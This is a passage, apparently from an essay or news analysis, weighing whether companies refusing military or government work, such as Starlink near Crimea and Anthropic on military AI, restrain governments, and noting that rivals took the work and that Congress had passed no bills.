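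But this check depends on who runs the company. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea also restrained a government, and many Ukrainians would not consider it a safeguard. One company's refusal also cannot protect anyone for long if its rivals accept the work, as eight companies did in May. A refusal can give legislators time and a reason to act. Senators wrote several bills on military AI after Anthropic refused, but as of early December Congress had enacted none of them. The committee draft that got furthest was vaguest about surveillance, the issue on which Anthropic had the best case that existing law was out of date.
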